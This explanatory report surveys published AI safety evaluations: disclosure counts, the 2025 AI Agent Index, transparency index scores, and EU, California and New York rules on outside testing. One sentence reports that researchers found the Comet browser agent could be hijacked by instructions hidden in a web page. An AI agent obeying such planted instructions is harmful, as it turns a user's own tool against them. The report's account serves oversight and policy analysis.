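Reuel and colleagues also made one of the largest counts of published evaluations. They collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They then looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Each topic received a score:

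- 0 if the report didn't mention an evaluation
- 1 for a vague mention
- 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand and interpret the result

Developers' own evaluations averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64, but the two samples were chosen differently, so the gap doesn't show that outsiders do three times as much or test three times as well. A developer's report gets a zero for every topic it leaves out, whereas outside studies were included because they had evaluated one of the topics. If a developer covers two of the seven topics in full detail and omits the rest, its average is (3 + 3) ÷ 7, or about 0.86. Two outside papers that each cover one of those topics equally well average 3. Apart from public leaderboards, the researchers also included only peer-reviewed outside work, and peer reviewers tend to demand detail.

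Outsiders wrote a great deal about bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, which they can study from a model's outputs. They published almost nothing about the working conditions of data labelers, and only 8% of developers' release reports mentioned the subject. Lack of access is a likely explanation for why outsiders published so little, since a researcher can't learn from a chatbot's replies who labeled its training data or what those workers were paid.

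The count shows little about testing for catastrophic risks. Reuel and colleagues left out joint reports with METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute because these dealt with subjects such as biological weapons. They also scored how much each report disclosed and did not judge the quality of the test.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined products instead of models. They chose 30 widely used AI agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, the Perplexity Comet browser and agent-building tools for businesses. For each one, they searched public documents for 45 pieces of information and asked the developer for corrections.

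Twenty-five of the 30 agents in the index had no published results from internal safety tests. The researchers found no information about testing by outsiders for 23 agents, and could document such testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Of the 240 safety entries in the index, 135 were blank. Business agents had the largest share of blank entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products.

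More autonomous products were not much better documented. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents operate at the highest levels of autonomy, but only four of those have published safety tests of the agent itself. Nearly all 30 products run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so somebody has usually tested the underlying model, but the finished product can have its own weaknesses. For example, security researchers found that attackers could take control of Comet by hiding instructions in a web page.

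*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Most companies published tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. Only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen. Usage data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

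The fall from 58 to 41 overstates how much more secretive companies became. Only nine of the 100 questions were the same in both years, and many of the new ones were stricter. The index also added companies that had never taken part. In 2024 all 14 companies submitted their own reports, but in 2025 only seven did, and Wan and colleagues had to search for information on the other six. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. Still, some of the decline is real. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it didn't.

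Companies can also rank differently when experts judge the quality of testing as well as disclosure. OpenAI came second to last in the transparency index among the six companies that index has scored every year. But in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with various outside testers. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies from public documents and the companies' survey answers. They did not test the products or audit the companies, so their grades also depend on what developers chose to reveal.

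### Why a missing report does not prove a missing test

The share of developers that publish a test is the product of two other shares:

share that publish = share that test × share of testers that publish

Developers have published internal safety results for five of the 30 agents in the index, or about 17%. This figure doesn't show how many developers run safety tests. It would be the same whether every developer ran tests and one in six published the results, or only one in six ran tests and all of those published them.

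Staufer and colleagues write "None" when they have confirmed that something doesn't exist and "None found" when they have failed to find it. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, so most of the blanks remain ambiguous.

The transparency index provides some evidence that companies often have information they don't publish. After Wan and colleagues showed companies their draft scores in 2025, the companies' replies raised the average score by almost 10 points. In the 2024 edition, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. The questions cover much more than testing, but the results show that a company's public documents are an incomplete record of what it does.

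Searchers also overlook published information. For the six companies that didn't submit reports, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat the search. The agent found relevant information that the human team had missed on about 13 questions per company, and missed information that the team had found on about eight. An index that relied on one search would therefore have recorded some published facts as missing.

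A gap in the record also doesn't show which shortage caused it. HubSpot's Breeze product, for example, lets businesses build their own agents on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use their agents, while the customers can't inspect the model. HubSpot hired an outside firm to look for security holes but didn't publish the method or results. If it has run no wider safety tests, the reason could be a lack of model access, usage data, skilled staff, money or interest. A shortage of staff can also prevent a company from reporting. One company declined to take part in the transparency index because its team was too busy to prepare a report.

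Developers' release reports scored an average of 2.25 out of 3 on environmental costs in the third quarter of 2022, but only 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The number of reports per quarter is small, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. The most plausible cause is unwillingness to report, since developers can probably still measure electricity use. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies didn't want to look bad.

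### What the rules require

Laws could reduce both problems by requiring more tests or requiring companies to say what they have tested. The most detailed rules are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as a possible source of "systemic risk".

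Appendix 3.4 of that chapter covers most of what evaluators say they lack. Under it, evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk, such as biology for biological weapons. Developers should give them suitable access to the model and information about it, engineering support, and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for an evaluation.

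The code's weak point is that it doesn't clearly define "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues explain that the term can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code doesn't specify what each involves or when it applies. They propose matching these three standards to their own access levels. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. Grey-box access, such as next-word probabilities, would suit a model with a large jump in ability. Full white-box access would be for exceptional advances, or for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. Regulators don't have to follow the researchers' interpretation.

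In practice, testing has been shorter than the 20-day example. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 after signing the code, but outside evaluators had less than a week to test it. This wasn't necessarily a violation, because the code's wording is flexible and Anthropic's own staff had more time.

Under the code, developers should also bring in qualified, independent evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It is also excused if it searches early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds no one qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment.

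The second exception turns the 2024 argument between Anthropic and METR into a legal question. If qualified evaluators are scarce, a rule without this exception could block a release through no fault of the developer. But the exception weakens developers' incentive to help new evaluators get started, since a shortage excuses developers from outside testing. Its effect depends largely on who decides that a candidate is unqualified.

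Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The AI Act is binding, so a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing these rules in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, whereas METR needed an invitation from Anthropic.

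It is hard to tell whether the code has changed what companies disclose. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on transparency than other companies, but mostly because they said more about matters such as usage policies. The companies prepared their reports in May and June 2025, before the final code came out, so the difference probably reflects which companies chose to sign.

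US state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

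New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties on large developers and is due to take effect in January 2027. Starting that same month, approved researchers may also be able to get some of ChatGPT's data under the EU's Digital Services Act.

Developers covered by SB 53 now have to say so if they used no outside evaluators, which would turn some of the index's "None found" entries into a confirmed "None". Staufer and colleagues stopped collecting data on December 31, 2025, the day before the law took effect, so their figures can't show whether it has worked. The law will also do little about many of the gaps they found. Companies that build agents on another company's model generally fall outside it because they don't train frontier models, and business agents had the highest share of missing safety information.
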